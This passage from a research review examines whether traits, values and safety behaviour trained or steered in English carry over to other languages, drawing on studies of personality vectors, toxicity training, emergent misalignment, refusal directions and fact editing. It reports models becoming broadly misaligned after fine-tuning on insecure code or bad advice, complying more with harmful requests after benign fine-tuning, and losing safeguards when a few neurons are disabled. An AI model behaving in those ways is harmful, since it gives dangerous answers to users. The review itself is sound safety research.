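All ten ratios are positive and below 1, as expected if representations are partly shared. If the two Korean traits are indeed swapped, correcting the swap makes the Korean ratios more uniform, ranging from 0.40 to 0.53, and leaves the mean gap unchanged.

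Ratios computed from the base row are much less stable. The high-trait vectors raised scores by an average of 1.19 points in English, 0.36 in Korean and 1.65 in Chinese, so the ratios to English are 0.30 for Korean and 1.39 for Chinese. The low-trait vectors lowered scores by 1.59, 0.96 and 0.33, which gives ratios of 0.60 and 0.21. The traits would seem stronger in Chinese than in English if we used only the high-trait vectors, but would barely seem to transfer to Chinese if we used only the low-trait ones. The gaps are the safer measure because nobody outside the project knows what the base row represents.

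Even the gaps give only rough transfer ratios, because the English models are the fine-tuned models themselves, equivalent to a coefficient of 1, while the Korean models use 1.4. A fair comparison would use the English gap at 1.4, which Sun and colleagues do not tabulate. That gap should be at least 2.78, because English scores kept moving as the coefficient rose, and it cannot exceed 4, the width of the scale. The Korean ratio would therefore be between 0.33 and 0.47, and the Chinese ratio between 0.49 and 0.71 if Sun and colleagues also used 1.4 for Chinese.

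Merging two deltas could also account for some of the lost effect, since the English models contain only one. A role-playing experiment by Sun and colleagues hints at this, because it used the same coefficients but was entirely in English. They merged the high-extraversion vector into a model trained to play historical and fictional characters, and Beethoven's extraversion rose from 2.4 to 3.9. This 1.5-point gain is slightly less than the 1.68 that the fine-tuned English model showed at a coefficient of 1, and the same as the gain in Chinese. Beethoven is one example that they chose to feature, so his result does not establish how much merging typically weakens the effect.

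A cleaner test would interview the merged Korean model in both English and Korean, so that only the language of the conversation differed. This would require no new training.

The higher Chinese ratio matches the prediction that a trait transfers better into a language with more training text. But different developers built the two hosts, the coefficients may differ, and the questionnaires may not measure quite the same thing. With one host per language, any of these could explain the difference between 0.47 and 0.71.

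### Traits or English wording

Sun and colleagues conclude that because the vectors worked in Korean and Chinese, they capture underlying traits rather than English ways of expressing them. If the models did reply in Korean, they are right at least that the vectors capture more than English expression, because a vector that only made cheerful English words more likely could not make a Korean answer sound extraverted.

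However, Sun and colleagues do not report the language of the replies. They gave the personality vector more than twice the weight of the Korean delta, and in Huang and colleagues' experiments a strong English behaviour delta made some models reply in English. That risk is probably smaller here because the personality vector came from briefly training a model that could already chat, while the Llama 2 chat vector had to supply the whole ability to converse. Still, Sun and colleagues could have checked every reply with a language detector, as Huang and colleagues did.

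In the example scoring prompt in their appendix, Sun and colleagues tell GPT-4o that the experimenter's conversations with the participant were in English. This may be the version for the English experiments, so it is not evidence that the Korean models answered in English. But if they reused it for Korean, the ratings could have been less reliable. Huang and colleagues got poor results when they scored Korean models with an English system prompt, and switched to prompts in other languages.

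Korean replies would rule out English wording as the whole explanation, but they would not show that the vector affects one specific trait. It could, for instance, make the model more positive in general, which would raise both extraversion and agreeableness. For Korean and Chinese, Sun and colleagues report only the score for the trait that each vector targets. Scoring all five traits after each merge would show whether the high-extraversion vector raises extraversion more than it raises the other four.

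The interview also measures how the model describes itself, and a model can say it is outgoing without being more talkative in other conversations. In English, Sun and colleagues had their models write 300-word self-introductions and counted words in categories linked to each trait. When they merged five vectors using DARE, the coefficients correlated with these word counts at 0.30, compared with 0.65 for the interview scores. They report no such counts for Korean or Chinese, so the evidence in those languages is limited to self-description.

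Sun and colleagues also support their conclusion by running the same input through two models and computing the cosine similarity of the activations at each layer. On the BFI questions, the activations of the original and fine-tuned models grew less similar with depth, and the similarity fell faster after about layer 16 of 32. When they gave the original model a prompt describing the personality, its similarity to the fine-tuned model stayed above 0.90 at every layer. On mathematics problems, the activations of the original and fine-tuned models hardly differed. Sun and colleagues infer that Llama already represents the Big Five and that the vectors strengthen those representations.

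This result agrees with the evidence that fine-tuning often uses persona directions learned in pretraining, but it is weak evidence about Korean because Sun and colleagues ran the comparison on their English fine-tuned models, not the merged Korean or Chinese ones. A similarity of 0.90 is also hard to interpret without a mismatched case, such as comparing a model fine-tuned for extraversion with one prompted to be neurotic. If that pair also scored 0.90, the match would reflect the shared questions or the casual tone more than the trait. The drop after layer 16 could mean that the trait becomes more prominent in later layers, or that the models are preparing different words, since the last layers turn shared content into a particular language.

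Sun and colleagues' cosine similarities, which were above 0.3 across the ten vectors, give a rough idea of how much of each vector is not about its trait. If vectors for opposite ends of a trait contained only that trait, they should point in roughly opposite directions and have a negative similarity. Suppose instead that both contain a common part c, at right angles to a trait part t:

δ_high = c + t and δ_low = c − t

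Their cosine similarity is then

(|c|² − |t|²) ÷ (|c|² + |t|²)

Under this simple model, a value of 0.3 means that the shared part makes up 65% of each vector's squared length and the trait part 35%, though the real vectors will not be perfect mirror images. The shared part may include short informal replies, a human-like voice, and a preference for English. It cancels out of the difference between δ_high and δ_low, which is another reason to trust the gaps more than the shifts from the base.

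### Controls that the experiment lacks

A neutral control delta would measure the shared part directly. One could write replies to the same BIG5-CHAT opening lines without any trait in mind, train the delta on them, and merge it into the Korean model at the same coefficient. Subtracting its effect from that of the high-extraversion vector would leave the part due to extraversion. Merging the control into the Chinese model would also show whether training on this kind of dialogue makes that model more neurotic regardless of trait.

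*Persona Cartography* (2026) shows why such a control is useful. The researchers trained low-rank adapters to raise or lower each of the Big Five traits in six models from three families, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters. Each adapter mostly moved its own trait steadily as its coefficient increased, and the effects of several adapters roughly added up. The researchers also used the same procedure to train a control adapter, with instructions not to vary on any of the five traits, but it still changed the model's behaviour. In one test of how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct apologised after a user wrongly told it that it had made a mistake, the control adapter changed the rate almost as much as the high-agreeableness adapter did. Without the control, the researchers could have mistakenly credited nearly all of the high-agreeableness adapter's effect to agreeableness.

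The control may not have been perfectly neutral, since instructing a model not to vary on five traits could itself make it bland or accommodating. The training procedure also seems to affect how much the high and low adapters for a trait have in common. In this project they had negative cosine similarity, unlike the vectors of Sun and colleagues, although both groups used the same Llama model. This project trained its adapters on pairs of preferred and rejected replies written by the same teacher model, so style common to both replies would tend to cancel out, leaving more of the trait. Such adapters might therefore transfer more cleanly to other languages, but the published tests do not compare languages.

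A reviewer quoted in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) makes a similar demand of a paper on personas in weight space. The paper compared its persona directions with random ones, and the reviewer says it should also have included a delta from fine-tuning on general instruction data. Comparison with a random delta does not show whether any fine-tuning on conversations would have had the same effect.

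Another useful comparison would be a personality vector trained in Korean, which would show how strong an effect can be measured with the Korean host and questionnaire. If that vector also produced a gap of about 1.3 points, English training would not be the reason for the smaller Korean effect, and the merge or the questionnaire would be more likely causes. If it produced a gap of 2.8 points, the language of the training data would be the likely cause.

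Comparing the weights of the two vectors would be a poor substitute for this test. *Improving Training Efficiency and Reducing Maintenance Costs via Language Specific Model Merging* (2026) reports that adapters trained on the same task in different languages had comparatively low cosine similarity, even for related languages such as English and German. The researchers suggest that the model may adapt to the task differently in each language. But low-rank adapters start from random values, so even two trained on identical English data can differ. A Korean extraversion vector could point in a very different direction from the English one and still make the model behave in much the same way.

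The Korean and Chinese results are weak evidence of how well merging would work for low-resource languages. The merge requires a working chat model in the target language, built on top of Llama. Developers had already built such models for Korean and Chinese, but many low-resource languages lack a good one.

Sun and colleagues also did not run the simplest comparison, which would be to add a personality vector to the original Llama model, with no language delta, and interview it in Korean. They made vectors for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was trained on many languages, but report only its English results. There appears to be no published replication of their experiment in any other language, so the direct evidence on whether personality vectors transfer across languages still consists of these 20 scores from two host models.

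## Training on English only and testing in other languages

A simpler test than merging is to fine-tune a multilingual model on English examples and then prompt it in other languages. The result is the starting model plus one delta at a coefficient of 1, with no second delta that could interfere and no host with extra training in the test language. Most researchers who have used this design studied harmful behaviour, a few studied political opinions, and apparently none has studied the Big Five. Changes learned in English usually appeared in other languages, but unevenly, and very little of the evidence covers low-resource languages.

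### Preference training against toxic text

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, ran an early experiment of this kind. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. For a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻, training minimises

loss = −log σ(β[log(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻))])

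Here p is the probability that the model in training gives a reply, p₀ is the same probability for the starting model, β is a constant, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Since both replies are in English, making English more likely in general would hardly lower the loss. DPO may therefore be less prone than ordinary fine-tuning to make a model switch to English.

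The training set had 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. Li, Yong and Bach tested the models on about 1,000 prompts meant to provoke toxic text, in 17 languages including Chinese, Arabic, Korean, Russian and Indonesian. Each model generated 25 short continuations per prompt, and Perspective API, an automatic scorer, rated them for toxicity. The table gives the chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic, averaged over the languages.

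| Model | Before | After | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% | 92% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% | 86% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% | 71% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% | 61% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% | 69% |
| Aya 23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% | 59% |

Li, Yong and Bach trained all the weights of the two smallest models. For the others, they trained low-rank adapters with under 2% as many parameters, which they think explains the smaller falls. Multilingual pretraining does not seem to have determined how much a model improved, because the multilingual Aya 23 improved slightly less than the two Llama models, which were pretrained mostly on English.

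The models also wrote somewhat less fluently after training, with mGPT's perplexity rising from 18.7 to 23.7. Worse writing might by itself make a model less toxic, but a general loss of ability is unlikely to explain the drop in toxicity in BLOOM 7.1B, which scored about the same as before on knowledge and reasoning tests in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese.

Some safety training transfers less well. Li, Yong and Bach cite several earlier studies in which training models to refuse malicious requests had limited effect in other languages, even in Chinese. These results fit poorly with the prediction that refusals should transfer easily because they depend on meaning. Refusal may transfer less well than reduced toxicity because a model can become less toxic by doing less of something, whereas to refuse, it must recognise a harmful request in the new language and then produce a different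 kind of reply.

### Toxic neurons shared between languages

Li, Yong and Bach also examined why the change spread. Part of each layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works like a large collection of read-and-write pairs. For an activation x it computes

MLP(x) = Σⱼ f(kⱼ·x) vⱼ

Each neuron j takes the dot product of its input with its key vector kⱼ and adds a multiple of its value vector vⱼ to the output, as the rank-one delta does with a and b. The function f suppresses most negative dot products. An English-trained change to a neuron will affect Korean text if Korean prompts also activate that neuron and its value vector also makes Korean words more likely.

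To find toxic neurons in mGPT, the researchers trained a classifier to tell toxic English comments from ordinary ones. From the model's 196,608 value vectors, they took the 100 closest to the direction the classifier had learned, then kept the 36 whose neurons were active when the model continued toxic English prompts.

Some of the 36 value vectors promoted related words in several languages at once, such as sexual vocabulary in English, Spanish, French and Russian. The same neurons also activated on toxic prompts in many languages. Li, Yong and Bach call this "dual multilinguality" because both the keys and the values are multilingual. Turning down all 36 neurons, without any training, cut average toxicity over the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. Turning up four of them made the model complete "I want to" obscenely in English, Chinese, French and Spanish. After DPO, the 36 neurons activated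 less in every language.

This is good evidence that the shared neurons cause toxic text in many languages. However, both steps of the search used English, so they could not have found a neuron that promotes toxicity only in Korean. Such neurons might account for some of the toxicity that remained after training. The neuron experiments also used only mGPT, which is small by current standards.

Refusals may depend on a similarly small set of neurons. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) found that fewer than 0.3% of a model's neurons regulate safety across languages, and that disabling them largely removed its safeguards. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) looked at pathways through several layers instead of single neurons, and found that a few of these pathways carry safety behaviour from high-resource languages to others. A trait such as extraversion may depend on more components, because it shows in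 many small choices of wording and content.

### Sentence retrieval as a predictor

Toxicity fell by different amounts in different languages. In mGPT it fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. Li, Yong and Bach tested whether bilingual sentence retrieval, which matches sentences to their translations, could predict these differences. They used 200 toxic prompts with translations and averaged the retrieval accuracy over all of mGPT's layers. Liu and Niehues used the same kind of measure for overlap.

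Retrieval accuracy correlated at 0.73 with the percentage fall in toxicity, so it accounted for about half of the variation in that fall between languages. Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Swedish, German and French had the highest accuracy and the largest falls. The researchers saw similar patterns in Llama 2 and BLOOM 7.1B.

The correlation does not show that better matching causes better transfer. The seven languages at the top are all related to English and use the same alphabet. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, where toxicity fell least by this measure, had the least text in mGPT's training data. Any of these differences could affect both retrieval and transfer. When Veitsman and colleagues improved the match between languages in XLM-R, transfer hardly changed. Retrieval is still useful for a rough forecast because it requires only translated sentences, not fine-tuning.

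The 17 languages included no low-resource ones, because Perspective API does not cover them. Extending the trend would suggest smaller effects in Yoruba or Quechua. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) is consistent with this. It found that prompts in such languages connected only weakly to the internal patterns that models use for safety in English. This evidence is correlational and comes from comparing activations, so it does not measure how much a change trained in English would affect the replies.

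### Emergent misalignment in eight languages

The experiments on toxicity trained models to behave better, whereas work on emergent misalignment tests whether bad behaviour spreads.

In the original demonstration of emergent misalignment, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the same effect from incorrect advice in eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines emergent misalignment more strictly. Fine-tuning must increase misaligned behaviour on prompts outside the training subject, the harmful content must also be outside that subject, and the change must be more than a loss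 of ability.

*Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, comes closest to testing whether a character change learned in English reaches low-resource languages. The researchers fine-tuned Tiny Aya, a family of multilingual models with 3.35 billion parameters, on English datasets of what they call "insecure text". They then tested it in English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba. Misalignment appeared in all eight languages, but to different degrees. They also report what appears to be a shared misalignment direction inside the model, and that misalignment transferred most strongly to languages whose internal representations overlapped most with this direction.

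The result is important because Hausa and Yoruba have far less text online than any language in the toxicity experiment. But the abstract gives no rates, so readers can't calculate transfer ratios or tell whether the effect in Yoruba was large or barely detectable. The role of the shared direction depends on when the researchers measured the overlap. It is a genuine predictor if they measured it before fine-tuning. Otherwise, the correlation may partly reflect the result itself, because a model that gives more misaligned answers in Turkish will probably also have more misaligned activations in Turkish.

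Tiny Aya's replies are also hard to score because many are confused. In Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, a volunteer team tested the model with harmful prompts that mixed English with Hindi or Romanian. Before any fine-tuning, about 30% of its replies were confused; for example, it answered in the wrong language or treated the prompt as a translation task. A test that recorded only harmful and harmless replies would have rated the model 96% safe, although it refused only 66% of the prompts. After fine-tuning on English, about 44–45% of replies were confused. The prompts mixed languages within a sentence, so these rates may not hold for prompts entirely in Hausa, but counting confused replies as safe could still make a low-resource language look safer than it is.

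A model can also tie misalignment to situations that resemble its training data. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), the researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. Misaligned answers almost disappeared on the usual questions, but adding a system prompt about coding raised the rate tenfold, though only to 0.41%. English could act as a cue in the same way, since every training example contains it. A trait might then appear strongly in English and weakly in other languages, even if the model could express it in all of them.

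### Harmless training in nine languages

A model's behaviour can also change in another language when nobody trained it to. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 English prompts and responses, checked that none concerned safety, and translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They fine-tuned six small models separately on each of the nine versions. They then sent each model 440 harmful requests, both in English and in the language of its training data, and measured how often it complied.

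The table shows the results for two of the models in three training languages.

| Model | Training language | Compliance in English | Compliance in training language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2% → 65.5% | same test |
| Gemma 3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5% → 38.4% | same test |
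| Llama 3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |

Training Gemma on Hindi had the side effect of raising compliance by 46.6 points in English but only 25.4 points in Hindi. Training Llama on Hindi made it more compliant in English but less compliant in Hindi. A change is therefore not always strongest in the language of its training data.

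These experiments mostly test how training in other languages affects a model's behavior in English, which is the reverse of this report's question. Only a small supplementary experiment tested English-trained models in another language, using Hindi and models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. In the main experiment, larger models usually changed less than the smallest ones. Gemma 3 4B complied with about four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese after training on Portuguese, while training on English hardly changed its compliance in English.

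Native speakers found that 17% of a sample of the Irish translations were inaccurate, compared with at most 2% for the other languages, so poor data may explain some of the Irish results. Hawkins and colleagues also measured how far fine-tuning moved the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in each model's activations. In five of six models, training on English moved this direction the most but often left compliance closest to its original level. A large internal change therefore does not reliably predict a large change in behaviour.

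Ordinary fine-tuning by itself can change refusals in a second language, which is another reason to compare personality deltas with a neutral control delta.

### Factual edits that stay in one language

Changes to facts behave very differently. For *CLM-Bench*, Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026) wrote 1,010 false statements in Chinese, with English counterparts. One replaces the manorial economy with industrial manufacturing as the main economic form of medieval Europe. They inserted 1,000 of them at a time into four models, using methods that directly calculate a weight change for each fact. They then tested whether a fact inserted in one language appeared in the other.

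The clearest results come from applying MEMIT, one of these editing methods, to Llama 3 8B. Each score is the share of answer tokens that matched the inserted facts.

| Language of the edits | Score in Chinese | Score in English |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 63.2% | 19.6% |
| English | 44.4% | 75.5% |
| Both | 63.2% | 72.7% |

Most of the 44.4% in Chinese is probably what the model would score without any editing, rather than transfer from English. Hu, Zhou and Xiao's tables do not include the unedited model, but results for another method, PMET, suggest what it would score. With PMET, Llama scored between 42% and 43% in Chinese and about 20% in English, whichever language the researchers edited in. Those edits apparently failed to insert the facts, so the scores should be close to those of the unedited model, which can match some tokens by chance or through common words. If so, the English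 MEMIT edits raised the English score by about 56 points and the Chinese score by about one, a transfer ratio of about 0.02.

The weight changes for the two languages were also almost at right angles, with cosine similarities of 0.027 to 0.042 in the layer the researchers examined. When they inserted facts in both languages together, the change was close to the sum of the two separate ones. The test scores are consistent with this low similarity, which would prove little on its own, as with adapters trained in different languages.

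The experiment covers only two languages, both with plenty of training text. Qwen 2 had substantial Chinese training and showed the same pattern with MEMIT, so a lack of Chinese data cannot explain the result, at least for that model.

### Why a disposition might spread where a fact does not

The difference may come from which inputs a weight change affects. MEMIT inserts a fact by changing how the model processes a particular subject, such as "medieval Europe", while leaving other text alone as far as possible. The Chinese name for medieval Europe produces a different activation, and if it overlaps little with the English one, the edit has little effect when the model reads the Chinese name. Training on a disposition uses thousands of examples about different subjects, so the change cannot depend on any single name.

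A small calculation shows how far this explanation goes. Suppose the activation for training example i is

hᵢ = s + e + tᵢ

where s is content that languages share and that bears on the disposition, e is the component for English, and tᵢ is the subject of the example. All three have length one, and the subjects point in unrelated directions. If the delta reads along the sum of N such activations, then

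a = N(s + e) + Σtᵢ

Over N examples, the shared part s and the English part each grow to length N, while the subject parts t, if unrelated, add up to a length of only about √N. With 6,000 examples, the shared and English parts are each about 77 times as long as the sum of the subject parts. The delta will then respond to almost any English text that contains s, whatever its subject. When the model is trained on a single fact, t is the same in every example, so it remains as strong as s.

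Averaging over subjects does not remove e, however, because every example is in English. Varied training data can explain why training on bad medical advice leads to bad answers about politics, but it does not fully explain why those answers would appear in Turkish. Transfer to Turkish still depends on the shared component s, and on whether the delta writes along a direction that has the same effect in both languages. Persona directions that exist before fine-tuning could provide such a direction, but a newly invented fact has no existing direction to use.

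This explanation is a hypothesis, but some evidence from within single models supports it. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports high cosine similarity between the weight changes from different misalignment datasets, whereas the edits in CLM-Bench were nearly perpendicular. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. They ranked each model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, by their role in misalignment, and three heads were in the top five for all three models. Replacing the contributions of each model's top five heads with those from the original model cut misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine, from 50.7% to 12.5% for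 finance and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports.

These similarities are between training subjects, not languages, and they have exceptions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compared models trained on advice with models trained on code and found that their misalignment directions had low and sometimes negative cosine similarity. Removing the direction taken from a code-trained model even increased misalignment in a model trained on bad medical advice. If changing the format of the training data can have this much effect, changing the language might too.

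The comparison with CLM-Bench also mixes differences in content and method. MEMIT is designed to limit its effect on unrelated text, while ordinary fine-tuning is not. A fair test would use one method for both kinds of content. For instance, researchers could fine-tune a model on English medical advice that contains particular false claims, then ask it in Chinese about those claims and about unrelated subjects. If the hypothesis is right, the model should give harmful answers on unrelated subjects in Chinese more reliably than it repeats the false claims. No published experiment appears to make this comparison.

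### Political and moral values

*Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2025) is the one detailed test of English-only training on political values. The researchers used DPO on statements from English party manifestos to make Phi-3.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B more left-wing or more right-wing. For each direction, they used 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing statements and showed each with the possible answers in both orders, giving 20,000 examples. To make a model more left-wing, they trained it to prefer agreeing with the left-wing statements and disagreeing with the right-wing ones.

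Phi and Llama were tested on 239 statements from European voting advice websites, in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Their opinions moved in the intended direction on most issues, and by nearly the same amount in all five languages. The shift to the right was larger than the shift to the left because both models started left of centre. After training, Phi showed no significant differences between languages, but Llama showed one on the welfare state after right-wing training.

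The new training was entirely in English, so the German and Italian answers could change only through something the languages shared. That makes the change stronger evidence of sharing than the models' similar opinions before training, which could have arisen separately in each language. The political shift also appeared when Weeber and colleagues asked the models to write short opinionated summaries, so it was not limited to agreeing or disagreeing with a statement.

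"Nearly the same amount" is a cautious reading of the graphs, not a measured ratio of 1. Some issues had few statements, such as 16 for restrictive migration policy, and a test that small can easily miss a moderate difference. All five languages are European and have plenty of training text. Weeber and colleagues expect that a language with less text would probably behave like English too, but the toxicity results suggest the opposite. Both could be right if a model falls back on English opinions in languages with little training text, but English fine-tuning changes its replies less in those languages.

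Models can start with different opinions in different languages. In *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026), average political scores ranged from −2.49 in Portuguese to +1.22 in Northern Sotho, a low-resource language of South Africa. English scored −1.10. With 62 statements per language, many confidence intervals were wide, but those for Portuguese and Northern Sotho were on opposite sides of zero. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) prompted models to take political roles in 14 languages. The language often moved scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points on a political compass, though the roles usually stayed in the same order. The transfer ratio compares shifts rather than final scores because of differences like these.

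In *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024) fine-tuned models in English to reduce bias and toxicity, after selecting models that could reply reasonably well in the test languages. According to a summary by Weeber and colleagues, DPO significantly reduced bias in other languages, with no systematic difference between Western and non-Western ones. Weeber and colleagues also describe earlier experiments by Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova, who fine-tuned models on Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian and measured cultural values in twelve languages. The changes in values varied by test language but depended little on the training language.

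In *Geometry of Values*, Agarwal and Choudhury (2026) built 12,000 moral dilemmas in which two of honesty, justice and autonomy conflict, with translations into Hindi, Arabic, Spanish and Chinese. They trained small Llama models to prefer one value over another, using separate training data for each language. To isolate the preference, they removed the part of each delta that came from learning to follow instructions. Subtracting what remained reversed the preference. This suggests that a delta can hold a value preference separately from the task format.

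The same dilemmas could be used to test transfer directly, by training a delta on the English versions and scoring it on the Hindi ones. Such a test should include prompting as a comparison, because prompts can also have less effect in Hindi. When the researchers told GPT-5 mini always to value honesty over justice, it chose accordingly in 85.8% of the English dilemmas but only 61.8% of the Hindi ones.

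Schwartz values, a standard list of ten basic human values that includes security, achievement and benevolence, would also suit this kind of test. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) changed how models rated selected values by fine-tuning the models on survey answers. Whether the changes carried over to judgments of real disputes posted on Reddit depended heavily on the model and the value. There appears to be no published test of whether English-only training on Schwartz values carries over to another language.

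## Steering traits and values with directions taken from English

Steering requires no training, so researchers can take a direction from English text once and try it in many languages. In most published tests, a direction taken from one language changed a model's output in others, sometimes as much as a direction taken from the target language did. Few of these tests concern personality. Most are about harmful requests, one is about figures of speech, and the one closest to testing a character trait is about evil.

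### From contrasting examples to a direction

Researchers usually find a trait direction, v, by subtracting a model's average activation without the trait from its average activation with it, as in *The Assistant Axis*. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes an automated version that needs only the trait's name and a plain-language description. Moskvoretskii and colleagues paired each of 20 prompts with five wordings of the instruction to show the trait, which gave 100 replies per persona.

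Many researchers then scale v to length one and set the steering strength with a separate number. They choose the layer and strength by trial and error. Moskvoretskii and colleagues, for example, used middle-to-late layers and a strength that kept the replies coherent.

The subtraction removes much of what is specific to English. Suppose an extraverted English reply produces the activation c + e + x and a reserved reply to the same question produces c + e − x, where c is the content of the conversation, e is the component for English and x is the trait. The difference is 2x, so e disappears. Ordinary fine-tuning on extraverted English replies doesn't include this subtraction, so e can become part of the vector that a delta responds to. But the subtraction cancels only what both sets of replies share. If the extraverted replies contain more American slang than the reserved ones, a component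 for slang stays in v.

Activations also differ in typical length between languages, so the same vector can have a stronger effect in one language than in another. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) therefore scaled their steering strength to the average activation length in each language. They also translated the whole prompt, because Qwen3-32B often answered in English when the prompt opened in English, whatever the language of the request.

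A steering vector could change the language of the reply. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) compares ways of steering a model into a chosen language, and a plain difference of averages worked better than more elaborate methods. The benchmark combines a score for using the right language with a score for relevance, so a model cannot do well by writing nonsense in the right language. A study of trait steering also needs to check both language and relevance.

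### Value directions in 16 languages

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, looked for directions for seven concepts: commonsense morality, deontology (judging acts by duties), utilitarianism (judging them by their effects on well-being), fairness, truthfulness, toxicity and harmfulness. They used Google Translate to translate English datasets for these concepts into 15 other languages, including French, Chinese, Swahili, Telugu and Chichewa. They tested Llama 2 chat, Qwen chat and BLOOMZ, which date from 2022 and 2023 and have long since been replaced by newer models. About 90% of Llama 2 chat's pretraining data was English, Qwen chat learned mainly from Chinese and English, and BLOOMZ had a more even mix of languages.

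Each dataset contains pairs of texts on opposite sides of a concept, such as a request for help with breakfast and a request for help with a bomb. Xu and colleagues recorded the activation at the last token of each text and averaged the differences over the pairs. Because the models only read these texts, the resulting directions describe the text being read rather than the model's own values.

To check a direction, the researchers took new pairs and counted how often the positive text had the larger dot product with that direction. Guessing would score 50%. Every model scored at least 65% in the languages of its pretraining data. The lowest score came from the smallest BLOOMZ model in Chichewa, which made up 0.00007% of that model's data. The largest BLOOMZ model, with 7.1 billion parameters, scored above 81% in ten of its twelve languages.

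The similarity between languages' directions depended on the mix of languages in pretraining. In BLOOMZ, the directions for Tamil, Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa, each at most 0.5% of the data, were the least like those for other languages. Yet Tamil and Telugu, which are related, had very similar directions, as did Swahili and Chichewa. In Llama 2, the directions for the other languages resembled one another more than they resembled those for English.

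The amount of training text can hide the effect of how closely related two languages are. Across all pairs of languages in Llama 2 7B, the similarity of the directions had almost no correlation with relatedness (−0.04). When Xu and colleagues grouped the languages by amount of training text and compared pairs within each group, the average correlation was 0.77.

The steering experiments covered only one of the seven concepts, harmfulness, and only Llama 2 chat models. They added the English direction while the model handled harmful requests in 11 other languages, and measured how much its rate of compliance changed. On average, the English direction changed compliance 95 to 97% as much as a direction taken from the language itself. The average transfer ratios were 0.91, 0.99 and 0.93 for the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter models.

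Individual languages varied much more. In the largest model, the English direction had about 1.7 times the effect of the native direction in Spanish and 1.5 times in Japanese, but only 0.6 times in Hungarian and 0.5 times in Catalan. In the two smaller models, most rates were close to the maximum, leaving little room for such differences. The native directions also had an advantage, because Xu and colleagues tuned the layers and strength for each one separately, while the English direction kept the settings that worked best in English.

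Two directions can differ a good deal and still have the same effect, which could explain why English directions worked so well in Llama 2 even though they were unlike those from other languages. Suppose each language's direction has length 1 and is the sum of a shared part of length 0.8 and a language-specific part of length 0.6, with all these parts at right angles to one another. The cosine similarity between any two languages' directions is then 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. If only the shared part affects behaviour, the English direction pushes Spanish text as far as the Spanish direction does.

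The steering test left out Tamil, Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa, so it covered none of the languages where the directions agreed least in BLOOMZ. Xu and colleagues also did not test whether the directions for fairness or utilitarianism change a model's moral verdicts in any language.

### Later tests in newer models

Most follow-up work has focused on refusals. Yoo and colleagues cite a 2025 paper, *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, which found nearly parallel refusal directions in 14 languages. They also cite *BabelSteering* (Stein, Meier and colleagues, 2026), which showed that directions taken from English can make models refuse harmful requests more often in other languages. However, *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that directions taken from Bashkir and Tajik transferred poorly to English and had little or no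 measurable effect even in those two languages.

Steering can be fairly selective. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) added a direction for harmful content while a multilingual model processed requests in Indic languages. The model then refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only 4% of the harmless ones. A random direction of the same length made it refuse about 13% of the harmful requests.

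The same experiment included a second direction that cleanly separated refusals from compliant answers but had almost no effect when the researchers added it. A direction can therefore reliably indicate a behaviour without controlling it, so the recognition scores that Xu and colleagues report for the other six concepts do not show that those directions would steer a model.

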